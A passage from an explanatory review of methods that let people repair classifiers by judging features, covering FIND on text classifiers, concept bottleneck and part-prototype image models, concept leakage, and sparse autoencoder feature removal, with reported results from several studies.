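| Abuse, one annotator | 18 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

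On the biographies, disabling features based on the crowd's answers reduced the false positive gap by about a third and the false negative gap by more than half, but lowered F1 slightly. Some of the remaining features responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise", which indicate both gender and occupation. These features had stayed in the model because most crowdworkers judged their word clouds relevant to the occupation. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then had one annotator disable every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gender word, whatever else they contained. Both gaps shrank further, and F1 hardly changed.

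On the abuse data, disabling features based on the crowd's answers widened the false positive gap. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible", and these features remained active. Retraining may also have widened the gap, though the experiment did not test this. With 12 features disabled, the final layer had to rely more on the other 18, and it learned their new weights from the same biased data.

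The stricter rule reduced the false positive gap from 0.232 to 0.205, but this difference is no larger than the standard deviation across the three networks (0.03). Performance also dropped more than it did for the biographies, with F1 for the abusive class falling from 0.682 to 0.614. Waseem and Hovy's abusive texts include sexist ones, so a phrase about women can be real evidence of abuse, and removing every feature with a gender word removes some of that evidence.

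The researchers also tested the abuse classifiers on comments from Wikipedia discussions. The crowd's answers again increased the bias. The stricter rule reduced the false negative gap and left the false positive gap about the same. But the original classifiers had an F1 of only 0.179 for abusive comments in this collection, so they were of little use there with or without the repair.

The stricter rule requires little human insight, since a program with a list of gender words could apply it to the word clouds. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues introduced it only after examining the features the crowd had left in place. They did not compare FIND with simpler treatments of the training data. They cite earlier research that reduced gender bias by adding copies of the texts with the genders swapped, which works when someone has anticipated the fault. FIND's advantage would be revealing faults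 that nobody anticipated, but in this experiment the researchers knew about the bias from the start and wrote the instructions with it in mind.

### Texts from a different source

The third experiment tested FIND on data that differed from the training data. One set of networks learned to separate atheist from Christian posts in 20 Newsgroups, and the researchers tested them on the web pages about religion that Ribeiro and colleagues had collected. Another set learned to classify sentiment from reviews of clothes, shoes and jewellery. The crowdworkers answered the same kind of question as in the second experiment.

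| Training data | Test data | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Newsgroup posts | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Newsgroup posts | Web pages about religion | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews | Clothing reviews | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Clothing reviews | Music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Clothing reviews | Reviews of mixed products | 0.793 | 0.797 |

In the newsgroup classifiers, the researchers disabled an average of 14.33 of the 30 features based on the crowd's answers. Most of the benefit came in the atheism class, where F1 on the web pages rose by about 0.15 from only 0.567. Without the features for people's names, the networks had to rely on words such as "atheists" and "science". Ribeiro and colleagues' cleaned classifier had also done worse on the posts and better on the web pages.

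The clothing reviews had no fault as obvious as this. The crowd's answers led the researchers to remove six features, including one that responded to phrases like "my 3 year old son loves this". The pattern "my … year old" often occurs in positive reviews of children's clothes but is not a reason for the opinion. F1 rose by 0.006 on 8,302 music reviews and by 0.004 on 100,000 reviews of mixed products. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also report a gain on restaurant reviews. The music and mixed-product samples were large enough for even such small differences to be statistically significant, but few users would notice them. The researchers think the gains were small because most of the features were relevant anyway, so the networks already made most predictions for sound reasons.

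### Whether FIND avoids local decision pitfalls

No group in any of the three experiments corrected individual predictions. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues compared each network before and after the repair, so their results can't show that feedback on features works better than feedback on predictions. The closest comparison is with Wu and colleagues' sentiment study, but its participants also corrected features, and the two studies differ in many other ways.

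| | Practitioners in the sentiment study | FIND |
|---|---|---|
| Features judged | 56 of about 6,460 words and phrases | All 30 learned features |
| Information shown | One word, ten snippets and two F1 scores | One word cloud |
| Who decided | One practitioner | Ten crowdworkers, by majority vote in the second and third experiments |
| When changes took effect | After each decision | All at once, followed by retraining |
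| Running score | Yes | No |
| Tests | Texts from the same collection | Texts from the same and other collections, and gender gaps |

Each of these differences could explain part of FIND's success. Pooling votes removes many individual mistakes. If each of ten crowdworkers has a 70% chance of choosing the right class and their mistakes are independent, at least six will be right 85% of the time. Voting doesn't help when most people share a misconception, which is probably why the features that mixed gender with occupation or abuse survived.

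Applying all the changes together also prevents one decision from influencing the next. Wu and colleagues mention earlier work that collected feedback in batches to keep people from giving conflicting answers. Since the crowdworkers saw no running score, they could not favour changes that happened to suit a small development set. In the newsgroup experiment, a score from the same collection would have made the repair look harmful.

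The crowdworkers also saw less than the phrase "big picture of the model" suggests. Each question showed a word cloud for one feature. The cloud summarised how that feature behaved in all the training texts, which is more than ten snippets could show, but the question included no information about the other features or the effect of removing this one. These were local decisions by Wu and colleagues' definition. FIND obtained its overview by asking about every feature and combining the answers, rather than by showing each person the whole model.

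The two studies agree where their measurements overlap. On texts from the training source, average F1 fell by 0.011 in the sentiment study and by 0.006 to 0.025 when Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used majority votes. FIND's gains were in performance on other kinds of text and in differences between groups of people, neither of which the sentiment study measured. FIND's participants may have done better mainly because their models had faults to repair and the tests could detect the repairs.

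Two more comparison groups would have made the results easier to interpret. In one, a program would disable the same number of features at random and retrain the final layer. The first experiment partly makes up for the lack of this group, because disabling highly rated features did more harm than disabling poorly rated ones, but the tests of bias and distribution shift had no such control. In the other, a single person would decide whether to disable each feature in turn while watching a score. If that person did as well as the crowd, the improvement would be due to the learned features, and otherwise to the voting and the absence of a score.

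### Mixed features and larger models

Switching off a whole feature works best when the feature responds to a single pattern. One convolutional filter can detect several patterns, and if some are useful and others harmful, neither keeping nor disabling the filter is satisfactory. This is less of a problem when correcting individual words, since someone can remove "she" and keep "nursing". Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues recommend combining FIND with methods that train a network to separate different kinds of information, so that each feature is easier to judge.

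The work also grows with the number of features. At ten answers per feature, a network with 30 features needs 300 answers. BERT-base, a 2018 language model that is small by later standards, passes 768 features to its final layer, so the same procedure would need 7,680. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest disabling attention heads instead, the components that such models use to relate words to one another, because there are fewer of them, but they did not test this. Their published code supports only convolutional networks. According to its documentation, support is planned for recurrent networks and transformers, the family that includes BERT.

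Word clouds raise a smaller, practical concern about privacy. They consist of phrases from the training texts, so crowdworkers may see sensitive material if the texts are medical notes or private messages.

### Using people's judgments to flag errors

People's judgments about features can also be useful without changing the model. Liu, Guo and Mahmud (2021), in *When and Why does a Model Fail?*, used these judgments to identify predictions that were likely to be wrong. The features were single words, so people did not have to interpret word clouds. The program measured a word's global importance by deleting it from every training text that contained it and averaging the changes in the model's probabilities.

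Crowdworkers then checked the 2,000 words that pushed the model most strongly towards "positive" or "negative". They saw each word with a dictionary definition and rated whether the direction was right. Five people rated each word, and the researchers collected 10,155 judgments within an hour. They got usable answers for 1,725 words, 161 of which pushed the model in the wrong direction. For example, the model treated "netflix" and "midterm" as negative, and the restaurant names "panera" and "popeyes" as positive.

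A wrong word does not always cause a wrong prediction, so the method calculates how much a prediction depends on such words:

e = (contributions of the wrong words) / (contributions of all words that support the prediction)

The model classified "Panera gives me diarrhea" as positive. LIME gave "panera" a contribution of 0.576 and "gives" one of 0.046, so e, the share of their sum that comes from "panera", is 0.576/0.622, or 0.93. In "Panera is good", which the model also classified as positive, "panera" contributed 0.153 and "good" 0.152, so e is 0.50. A user chooses a threshold, and the program flags every prediction with a higher e.

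On a standard collection of tweets, 67.7% of the flagged predictions were wrong with a threshold of zero and 85.9% with a threshold of 0.4. The model was wrong on 53.7% of the whole collection, so the first figure is only 14 percentage points higher than flagging predictions at random would give. A fairer test is a comparison with uncertainty sampling, which flags the predictions with the lowest confidence and needs no human judgments.

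| Share of flagged predictions that were wrong | Lowest confidence | Words judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0.710 | 0.820 |
| First 200 | 0.685 | 0.805 |
| First 300 | 0.686 | 0.750 |
| First 400 | 0.692 | 0.698 |

The word judgments helped most with the predictions that the method ranked as most suspicious. At a threshold of 0.4, about 40% of the errors it found were predictions that the model had given a probability above 0.7. Uncertainty sampling and ordinary active learning would probably have missed these errors.

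Flagging a word by mistake also does less harm than disabling it by mistake. If the crowd wrongly flags a useful word, users see some unnecessary warnings, but the model can still use the word as evidence. However, the model keeps making the same errors. Liu and colleagues leave repairing the model with the flagged words to future work, and they did not compare their method with asking people to check individual predictions.

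### Later tools and the missing comparison

Later work has tended to combine the two kinds of feedback rather than compare them. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) identifies FIND as the method most similar to its own. Both methods build global explanations from explanations of single texts, but the 2022 method is designed for examining individual examples and whole datasets, while FIND disables features for all texts.

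*XMD* (2022) describes a tool with two feedback screens. On one, a person corrects the explanation of a single text, for instance by removing "muslims" from the reasons for classifying it as hateful. On the other, they review a list of the words that matter most for a class across the whole task, and can click on a word to see examples that contain it. Having the same people use both screens for the same length of time would provide much of the comparison that FIND lacks, although the features would be words rather than learned features.

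In their survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point to two studies that compared feedback on features with labelling while taking people's effort into account. Kulesza and colleagues gave people equal time either to correct a classifier's words in EluciDebug or to label examples. Yao and colleagues measured how long people needed with each method to reach the same improvement, using feedback in which people explained how they would have reasoned about a text the model got wrong. Neither study asked people to judge learned features. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no study that measured the total resources needed to compute the explanations, collect the feedback and update the model.

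*Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano, 2024) divides a budget of expert effort between questions about single texts and questions about rules that label many texts at once. After the expert labels a text, a program proposes rules that would give it the same label. Some rules use words in the text, and others use a language model's answers about it. For the review "I have been to this restaurant 3 times. I won't go back", the language model completes the sentence "Overall, the experience is …" with "terrible". The program then proposes a rule that labels any review with this completion negative, even if the reviews have no words in common.

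Across six datasets, ten questions to the expert produced F1 scores that existing active learning methods did not match with 100. Asking about both rules and single texts also worked better than asking about single texts alone, even when a question about a rule took up to nine times as much effort. This is some of the strongest evidence that one judgment about many examples can be worth more than many judgments about single examples. But the expert was helping to train a new classifier rather than repairing a faulty one, and a language model's answer to a fixed question is much easier to understand than an unnamed number inside a network. Karamanolakis and colleagues also found that, for rules written by experts, accuracy mattered more than the number of texts covered.

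No published study appears to have compared switching off learned features with correcting single predictions by giving the same people the same amount of time for each. The tools for such a study exist, but the field lacks an agreed test. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* calls for a benchmark that would measure both whether explanations help people and how efficiently they do so. One way to build it is to plant decoys in the training texts, such as a meaningless word that occurs only in one class. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also recommend exploring this approach. Because researchers would know what the fault was, they could measure how long people took to find it with each method and how much useful evidence the model still used after the repair.

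## Editing named concepts in image classifiers

FIND's crowdworkers had to work out from a word cloud what a feature meant. In some image classifiers, the features, called concepts, have names from the start, such as "stripes" or "bone spur". A person can correct a concept's value for one image or change how much the concept affects predictions for every image.

### From image to concepts to label

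In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) divide a network into two parts. The first, g, gives an image x a score for each concept on a fixed list. The second, f, uses those scores to predict the label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The scores form a bottleneck because f receives no other information about the image. Training requires images annotated with both the correct label and the concepts they show.

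Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks, grading arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts and identifying 200 species of bird using 112 attributes, such as wing color. The concept models graded the x-rays at least as well as an ordinary network. The best concept model misclassified 19.9% of the bird photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can replace the bone-spur score and have f recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with a program that looked up the recorded concept values. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the root-mean-square error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Corrections also improved bird classification, but a large improvement required correcting several groups of attributes. These corrections don't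 change the model, so it will make the same mistake on the next x-ray with a similar artefact.

A bottleneck can reduce reliance on a spurious feature even without corrections. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and reassigned the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, while the concept models misclassified 48% to 50%. Several species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the attribute appears against several backgrounds and is less closely tied to any one of them. Koh and colleagues don't expect this benefit from every list of concepts.

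### Correcting one concept locally and globally

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) distinguish local interventions, which correct a concept's score in one image, from global edits, which change a concept's weight for a class.

Suppose a model distinguishes keyboards from beds, and all the keyboards in its training images had a cat on them. The model uses two concepts, "keys" with a weight of +2 and "cat" with a weight of +3. Each concept scores +1 if the model detects it and −1 if it doesn't. The model multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results, and predicts "keyboard" if the total is positive. The table gives the total for three images, with the probability of "keyboard" in brackets.

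| Image | Before | After correcting the "cat" score in the first image | After setting the weight of "cat" to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed with a furry cushion that the model takes for a cat | +1 (0.73), wrong | −5 (0.01), right | −2 (0.12), right |
| Bed with a real cat | +1 (0.73), wrong | +1 (0.73), wrong | −2 (0.12), right |
| Keyboard without a cat | −1 (0.27), wrong | −1 (0.27), wrong | +2 (0.88), right |

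In the second and third images, the model is right about the cat, so the concept scores need no correction. The error is in the weight of "cat". But a global edit to that weight isn't enough if the model also misreads the image. Suppose an image shows a keyboard with no cat, and dust hides the keys. Both concepts score −1 and the total is −5. Setting the weight of "cat" to zero raises the total only to −2, which is still wrong, so someone also has to correct the "keys" score for that image.

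### Adding concepts to a trained network

Koh and colleagues' method needs concept labels for the training images, which few datasets have. Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoid this by adding the concepts after training:

1. They take a trained network and use its internal numbers for an image, called an embedding.
2. For each concept, they collect 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without. These can come from a different dataset.
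3. They train a linear support vector machine to separate the two groups of embeddings. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, c, represents the concept.
4. They score each new image on every concept.
5. They train a final layer to predict the label from the scores, leaving the network and the concept directions unchanged.

For an image with embedding e, the concept's score is

s = (e · c) / (c · c)

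where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If e is (3, 1) and c is (2, 0), the score is 6/4, or 1.5. An embedding that points away from c gets a negative score.

Training the final layer minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on its weights w:

λ/(N·K) · [α Σ|w| + (1 − α) Σw²]

N is the number of concepts, K is the number of classes and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set α to 0.99, so the penalty falls almost entirely on the absolute size of the weights. This drives many weights to zero and leaves fewer concepts for a person to check.

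The 50 pairs are unnecessary with CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its description similar embeddings. CLIP's embedding of the word "stripes" can serve as the direction for that concept. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the words from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "cats have whiskers".

If the concepts miss information that the task needs, a hybrid version adds a second predictor that supplies it directly from the embedding. This restores most of the lost accuracy, but it lets information reach the label without passing through any named concept.

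### Thirty people prune nine models

Yuksekgonul and colleagues first edited models with a known fault. They used ten scenarios based on MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by what appears alongside the main subject. In each scenario, one class always appeared with a particular object in training but not in testing. For example, every table in one training set was pictured with a dog. The researchers then set the class's weight for the spurious concept to zero, which they call pruning. This raised average accuracy on the class from 65.6% to 68.6%.

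Also scaling up the remaining positive weights to restore their original total raised accuracy to 75.0%. In the keyboard example, this would raise the weight of "keys" from 2 to 5. Without this step, a class that loses a large weight can be at a disadvantage against the others. Retraining on images from the test setting reached 85.9%, but requires having such images.

In the user study, 30 volunteers, all machine-learning practitioners or researchers, had to find the faults themselves. Each edited models for nine scenarios with five classes. For each model, they saw the name of the affected class and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for it. Their instructions were to remove concepts that might keep the model from working in the real world. They did not know which object had appeared with the class in training, and they saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all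 nine scenarios.

The comparisons included two automatic pruning methods, each removing as many concepts as the volunteer had. Random pruning chose them at random from the same ten. Greedy pruning repeatedly removed the concept whose removal most raised accuracy on images from the test setting. The last column averages the published results for the nine scenarios.

| Average accuracy | Affected class | All five classes |
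|---|---|---|
| No edits | 62.0% | 80.3% |
| Random pruning | 60.4% | 79.9% |
| Pruning by volunteers | 71.9% | 82.2% |
| Greedy pruning | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Retraining on images from the test setting | 82.4% | 79.9% |

The 30 volunteers removed 3.65 concepts per scenario on average and took 34 seconds. Each volunteer improved the models on average, but only eight did so in every scenario. Removing concepts at random lowered accuracy, so the benefit came from people's choices and not from having fewer concepts.

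The volunteers' edits left average accuracy on the other four classes almost unchanged. Retraining raised accuracy on the affected class more than the edits did, but lowered it on the other classes by about five percentage points, so the edited models did slightly better overall.

The results varied a lot between scenarios. For keyboards that had always appeared with cats, pruning by volunteers raised accuracy from 52.0% to 78.7%. For televisions that had always appeared with fireplaces, accuracy rose only from 42.0% to 45.9%. Volunteers beat greedy pruning in three scenarios, which is possible because removing the one concept whose removal helps most at each step does not always produce the best combination.

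The experiment is good evidence that people can repair a model by editing named features, at least when the fault is obvious and the interface has already identified the affected class. It doesn't show that global edits work better than local ones, because no group corrected concept scores or labels for individual images. Unlike the practitioners in Wu and colleagues' study, the volunteers saw ten concepts together and no running score, and the experiment did not vary either condition.

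Some later methods choose the edits automatically. *Intervening in Black Box* (2025) uses a validation set to find concepts that contribute to confusion between classes, then sets those concepts' weights to zero. Such a method needs validation images that expose the fault, whereas the volunteers could reject "cat" as evidence of a keyboard without seeing any images.

### Forbidding part of an image

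A part-prototype network learns its own concepts and shows them as pieces of training images. It compares every region of a new image with a set of learned prototypes, such as a wing or a patch of sky, and combines the best matches into a score for each class. If a prototype p and a region q are a squared distance d² apart in the network's internal space, the match is

act(p, q) = log(d² + 1) − log(d² + ε)

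where ε is a tiny constant. With ε at 10⁻⁸, the match is 18.4 for identical items, 0.69 at a squared distance of 1 and 0.22 at a squared distance of 4.

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, let people correct these prototypes with a method called ProtoPDebug. For each prototype, a person looks at the training images that match it best. If the prototype has picked out a patch of sky instead of a bird, the person forbids it, either for one class or for all classes. The program then cuts out the offending region and stores it. A person can also mark a good prototype to keep. Training continues with an added forgetting loss:

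forgetting loss = (1/v) Σ over classes [largest act(p, r)]

Here v is the number of classes, p runs over a class's prototypes and r over the regions forbidden for that class. The loss is large if any prototype resembles a forbidden region, and training reduces the loss by moving the prototype away from that region. A similar term favors prototypes that stay close to the regions a person wants to keep. Because the forgetting loss applies to the prototypes, one judgment affects how the model classifies every image. The prototype can also learn something more useful, whereas FIND's mask only switches a feature off.

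Bontempelli and colleagues compared this method with IAIA-BL, which trains prototype networks with a penalty for predictions made for the wrong reasons. IAIA-BL needs a mask marking the relevant pixels in each annotated image. For the comparison, they used photographs of five bird species and added a colored square to every training image of three species, with a different color for each. The test images had no squares.

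| Supervision | Amount of annotation | Result on the test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Much worse than a network trained without squares |
| Masks | 3 images | No improvement |
| Masks | 5%, 20% or 100% of training images | Better with more masks, but still worse than a network trained without squares |
| Forbidden regions | 3 regions, one per square | As good as a network trained without squares |

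This comparison is closer to a direct test of the argument for feature-level feedback than any of the text studies. Both methods corrected the same type of network, and three judgments about features helped more than supplying masks for every training image.

The number of annotations understates the work, however. The program selects five images for each of the network's ten prototypes, so a person may have to look at 50 images to find the three regions. A square of uniform color is also an ideal target, because one example represents all the others. Water and foliage vary much more. The corrected network sometimes used water, which nobody had told it to avoid.

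On images with natural backgrounds, Bontempelli and colleagues needed several rounds of feedback. After someone forbade the network to use the tree branches behind one species, it began to use a chain that also appeared in pictures of that species. By the end, average F1 on the five species they corrected had risen from 0.56 to 0.62. In a test on chest x-rays, the network had to recognise COVID-19 in images from collections other than those it was trained on. Feedback on obvious faults, such as attention to areas outside the body, raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.54, which is a large gain, but the score is still far too low for diagnosis.

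### Scores that carry more than their names suggest

Editing the concept "cat" makes sense only if its score reflects cats and little else. Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries additional information that helps predict the label. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses it to classify people as male. Suppose the score for "young" is 0.91 for players on that team and 0.93 for other young people. Both scores indicate that the person is young, but the final layer can still distinguish the two groups.

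*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task with mutual information, I, a measure of reduced uncertainty like information gain. A concept leaks if

I(predicted concept; label) > I(true concept; label)

Leakage undermines both kinds of editing. Pruning a concept for team names would not remove the information stored in the concept "young". A local correction can also erase information that the final layer uses. Koh and colleagues trained one x-ray model with little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, and replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased its error.

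High accuracy on the concepts does not rule out leakage. Scores of 0.91 and 0.93 both correctly classify a person as young, but the difference between them can carry other information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* therefore proposes a test that starts with the concepts least related to the label. The test trains one classifier to predict the label from these concepts' true values and another to predict it from the model's scores for them. If the second classifier predicts the label better, the scores contain information about the label that the true values do not.

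Recent measurements suggest that more flexible concept models leak more. Concept embedding models, for example, represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify bird species from either the lists or the scores. Classifiers using the lists were 5.3 percentage points more accurate in one setting and 16.3 points more accurate in a harder one, so the lists held a lot of information that the scores did not show.

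A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for an energy-based model. The energy-based model scores low because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts.

One partial remedy is to round every concept's score to "present" or "absent" before passing it to the final layer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised way to limit the information that passes through. Rounding would prevent the model from distinguishing 0.91 from 0.93, but it would also remove legitimate differences in confidence.

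Editing can still be useful despite leakage, and experiments can test whether a concept's name matters. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raised the scores of concepts known to be present in test images from two large collections. As a control, it repeated the procedure after shuffling the pairing of concept labels and scores. The improvement depended on the correct pairing, so the scores matched their names well enough for corrections to help, although they may also have contained other information.

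### What takes the place of a pruned concept

Even without leakage, the remaining concepts may carry the same false evidence. A model that can no longer use "beach" to identify seabirds may use "water" instead. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) tested this with six users, who removed concepts from prototype networks with 100 to 200 concepts and from post-hoc models, of the kind Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced, with 10 to 30.

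One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains images of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land, and in the training images the background usually matches the bird. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, the combination of class and background on which the model is least accurate. CBDebug is Enouen and Galhotra's own method.

| Worst-group accuracy | Prototype network, Waterbirds | Prototype network, MetaShift | Post-hoc model, Waterbirds | Post-hoc model, MetaShift |
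|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| After removing concepts | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| After removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | – | – |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removing concepts helped the prototype network a little but harmed the post-hoc model. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that a model with so few concepts had made little use of the helpful ones while it could rely on the background. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' volunteers may have avoided this problem because they pruned concepts for only one class, while Enouen and Galhotra's users removed them for all classes.

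Ordinary retraining brought the fault back in another form. The post-hoc model no longer used "forest" and "tree" as evidence for landbirds but started using "bamboo". ProtoPDebug did not help here, although it had worked with colored squares. That earlier result may not apply to faults of this kind, because here the network was a different type and the backgrounds were more varied.

CBDebug uses the removed concepts to change the training data. It first scores every training image on them, so that a user's judgment about "beach" shows which birds appear on beaches. It then gives each image a weight:

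weight = P(shuffled) / P(original)

CBDebug uses a classifier to estimate the probability that an image's combination of label and background came from a copy of the data with shuffled labels, and the probability that it came from the original data. The image's weight is the first probability divided by the second. Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, and 95% of each type appear against the matching background. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the original data and 25% of the shuffled data, so each gets a weight of 10. Waterbirds on water get a weight of about 0.53. Label and background are no longer correlated in the weighted data, so a model retrained on them is less likely to learn a substitute for "beach". CBDebug also blends pictures of the unwanted concepts into some training images.

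The results are promising but unstable. The post-hoc model's 51.9% on Waterbirds has a standard deviation of 16.2 percentage points, and weighting alone did slightly better, at 55.6%. CBDebug also assumes that a concept that is misleading for one class is misleading for all of them, so it cannot treat snow as irrelevant to dogs but useful for recognising winter scenes.

Related concepts can also keep a correction to a single image from fixing the prediction. In an example from *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model classifies a locker room as a server room. Correcting the score for "electrical equipment" does not change this, because the model still detects a "circuit breaker". The prediction becomes correct when the program also applies the correction to the more specific concepts. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) does something similar for global edits. Its model also weights pairs of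 concepts, and removing a concept removes every pair that includes it.

### Faults missing from the list

A person can prune only the concepts on the list. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found misleading context in the weights of some models, such as "dining table" as evidence for a cup and "toilet" as evidence for a hair drier. But they note that inspecting the weights works only if the list includes the relevant concept. If the list had no entry for tables, the model could still pick up the context through related concepts, and a reader might not recognise the problem.

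An incomplete list of concepts also makes the model less accurate. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the original network was right 70.1% of the time, while a post-hoc model with 170 concepts was right 52.0% of the time. Using concepts from CLIP raised the post-hoc model's accuracy to 60.0%, but CLIP is less reliable for specialist terms such as "blue whitish veils", a sign of skin cancer.

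The hybrid version reached 68.0% with the original 170 concepts, but its second predictor may contain the same fault that someone has pruned. In the ten scenarios with a known fault, pruning and rescaling improved the hybrid models by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for the concept-only models. In the user study the gains were almost equal, at 9.4 and 9.9 points, so the second predictor does not always weaken an edit.

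Prototype networks don't need a list of concepts because they learn their concepts from the images. But Bontempelli and colleagues' networks had only two prototypes per class, so a weaker fault could stay hidden until someone removed a stronger one. The fault involving the chain, for example, stayed hidden until the one involving the branches was removed.

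## Removing irrelevant features found by sparse autoencoders

If a learned feature responds to both gender and nursing, FIND can only keep or disable the whole feature. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) split a language model's internal activity into narrower features before judging which ones to remove. Their repair method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), removed almost all the gender bias from a classifier whose training data contained no evidence of the problem. Other researchers have since reproduced the result and found that a much simpler repair, deleting words such as "she" from the training texts, works about as well on the same task.

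### Why single neurons mix patterns

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and recalculates the list layer by layer. Marks and colleagues call each position in the list a neuron. Neurons are the obvious units to inspect, but many respond to several unrelated things. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, one neuron seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences and to tokens with capital letters or numbers. Marks and colleagues could not tell whether it contributed more to recognising gender or profession.

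The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent far more patterns than it has neurons, and it can do so because only a few patterns occur at any point in a text. The model represents each pattern as a direction, which is a fixed combination of neuron values, and these directions overlap. Suppose a model has two neurons and three patterns: female words with the direction (1, 0), nursing words with (0, 1) and academic words with (−0.6, −0.8). The first neuron rises for female words and falls for academic ones. Setting that neuron to zero would remove the evidence of gender but also distort the evidence that someone is a professor.

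### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activity

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover such directions from the activity alone. Its encoder turns the activity x into a list of feature values f, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activity:

f = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D f + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices W_E and W_D and the biases b_E and b_D are set in training, and each column of W_D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

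loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activity is from the original. The second penalises the sum of the feature values, which favours explanations that use few features. λ sets the balance between the two. Without the sparsity term, an autoencoder with more features than neurons could copy the activity perfectly using combinations that mean nothing to a person.

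In the example with two neurons, a suitable encoder uses the three directions as the rows of W_E and has no biases. The table shows what this encoder does if every word present has a strength of 2.

| Words present | Neuron values | "Female" | "Nursing" | "Academic" | Rebuilt neuron values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| Nursing | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | (0, 2) |
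| Academic | (−1.2, −1.6) | 0 | 0 | 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| Female and academic | (0.8, −1.6) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | (0.32, −0.64) |

When one pattern occurs alone, the autoencoder recovers it exactly, and setting "female" to zero leaves the other two patterns unchanged. When female and academic words occur together, their patterns partly cancel out, and the autoencoder recovers only 40% of each. The error is the difference between the real and the reconstructed activity.

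Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32,768 features each, 64 for every neuron. For the classifier they used 16 autoencoders, one for the model's first representation of each token (its embedding) and three for each of five layers. They add each autoencoder's reconstruction error back to its output, so the model behaves exactly as before until someone removes a feature. But nobody can inspect or remove whatever the error contains.

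Autoencoder features are easier to understand than neurons. On an interpretability scale from 0 to 100, people rated the 30 neurons that mattered most to the biography classifier described below at 36.0, and the 30 most important autoencoder features at 81.5. They rated randomly chosen neurons at 32.6 and randomly chosen features at 52.8. The raters were machine-learning researchers from an online group, so the general public might do less well. The raters also tended to describe a feature by its topic ("text about politics") and overlook grammatical patterns such as plural nouns.

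### Estimating the effect of each feature

The 16 autoencoders have more than half a million features between them, so a program first has to find the few that a classifier relies on. It measures the classifier's error on a text as m = −log p, where p is the probability of the right class. The causal effect of a feature is the change in m when the feature is set to zero:

effect = m(feature set to zero) − m(feature unchanged)

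A positive effect means that the feature was helping. Calculating the effects exactly would require a separate run of the model for every feature and every text. A feature's effect can instead be estimated by multiplying the slope of m with respect to that feature by the change in the feature's value, and the slopes for all features can be calculated at once.

This estimate can be badly wrong if the classifier is already confident. Suppose a feature has a value of 2, each unit adds 1.5 to the score of the right class, and there is no other evidence. The probability of the right class is 0.95 with the feature and 0.5 without it, so the feature's true effect on the log probability is 0.64. At a value of 2, the probability is already close to 1 and hardly changes, so the slope gives an estimate of only 0.14. Averaging the slopes at ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1.8 gives a much closer estimate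 of 0.71. Marks and colleagues use this averaging method, which is slower but more accurate in the model's early layers. They add up each feature's effects over all the tokens in a text, average the totals over the texts and keep the features above a threshold.

### Training data that cannot reveal the fault

Marks and colleagues ran their test on online biographies like those used to test FIND. Every professor in their training set was a man and every nurse was a woman. They averaged Pythia-70M's activity over each biography and trained a logistic regression on these averages to predict the profession, without changing the language model.

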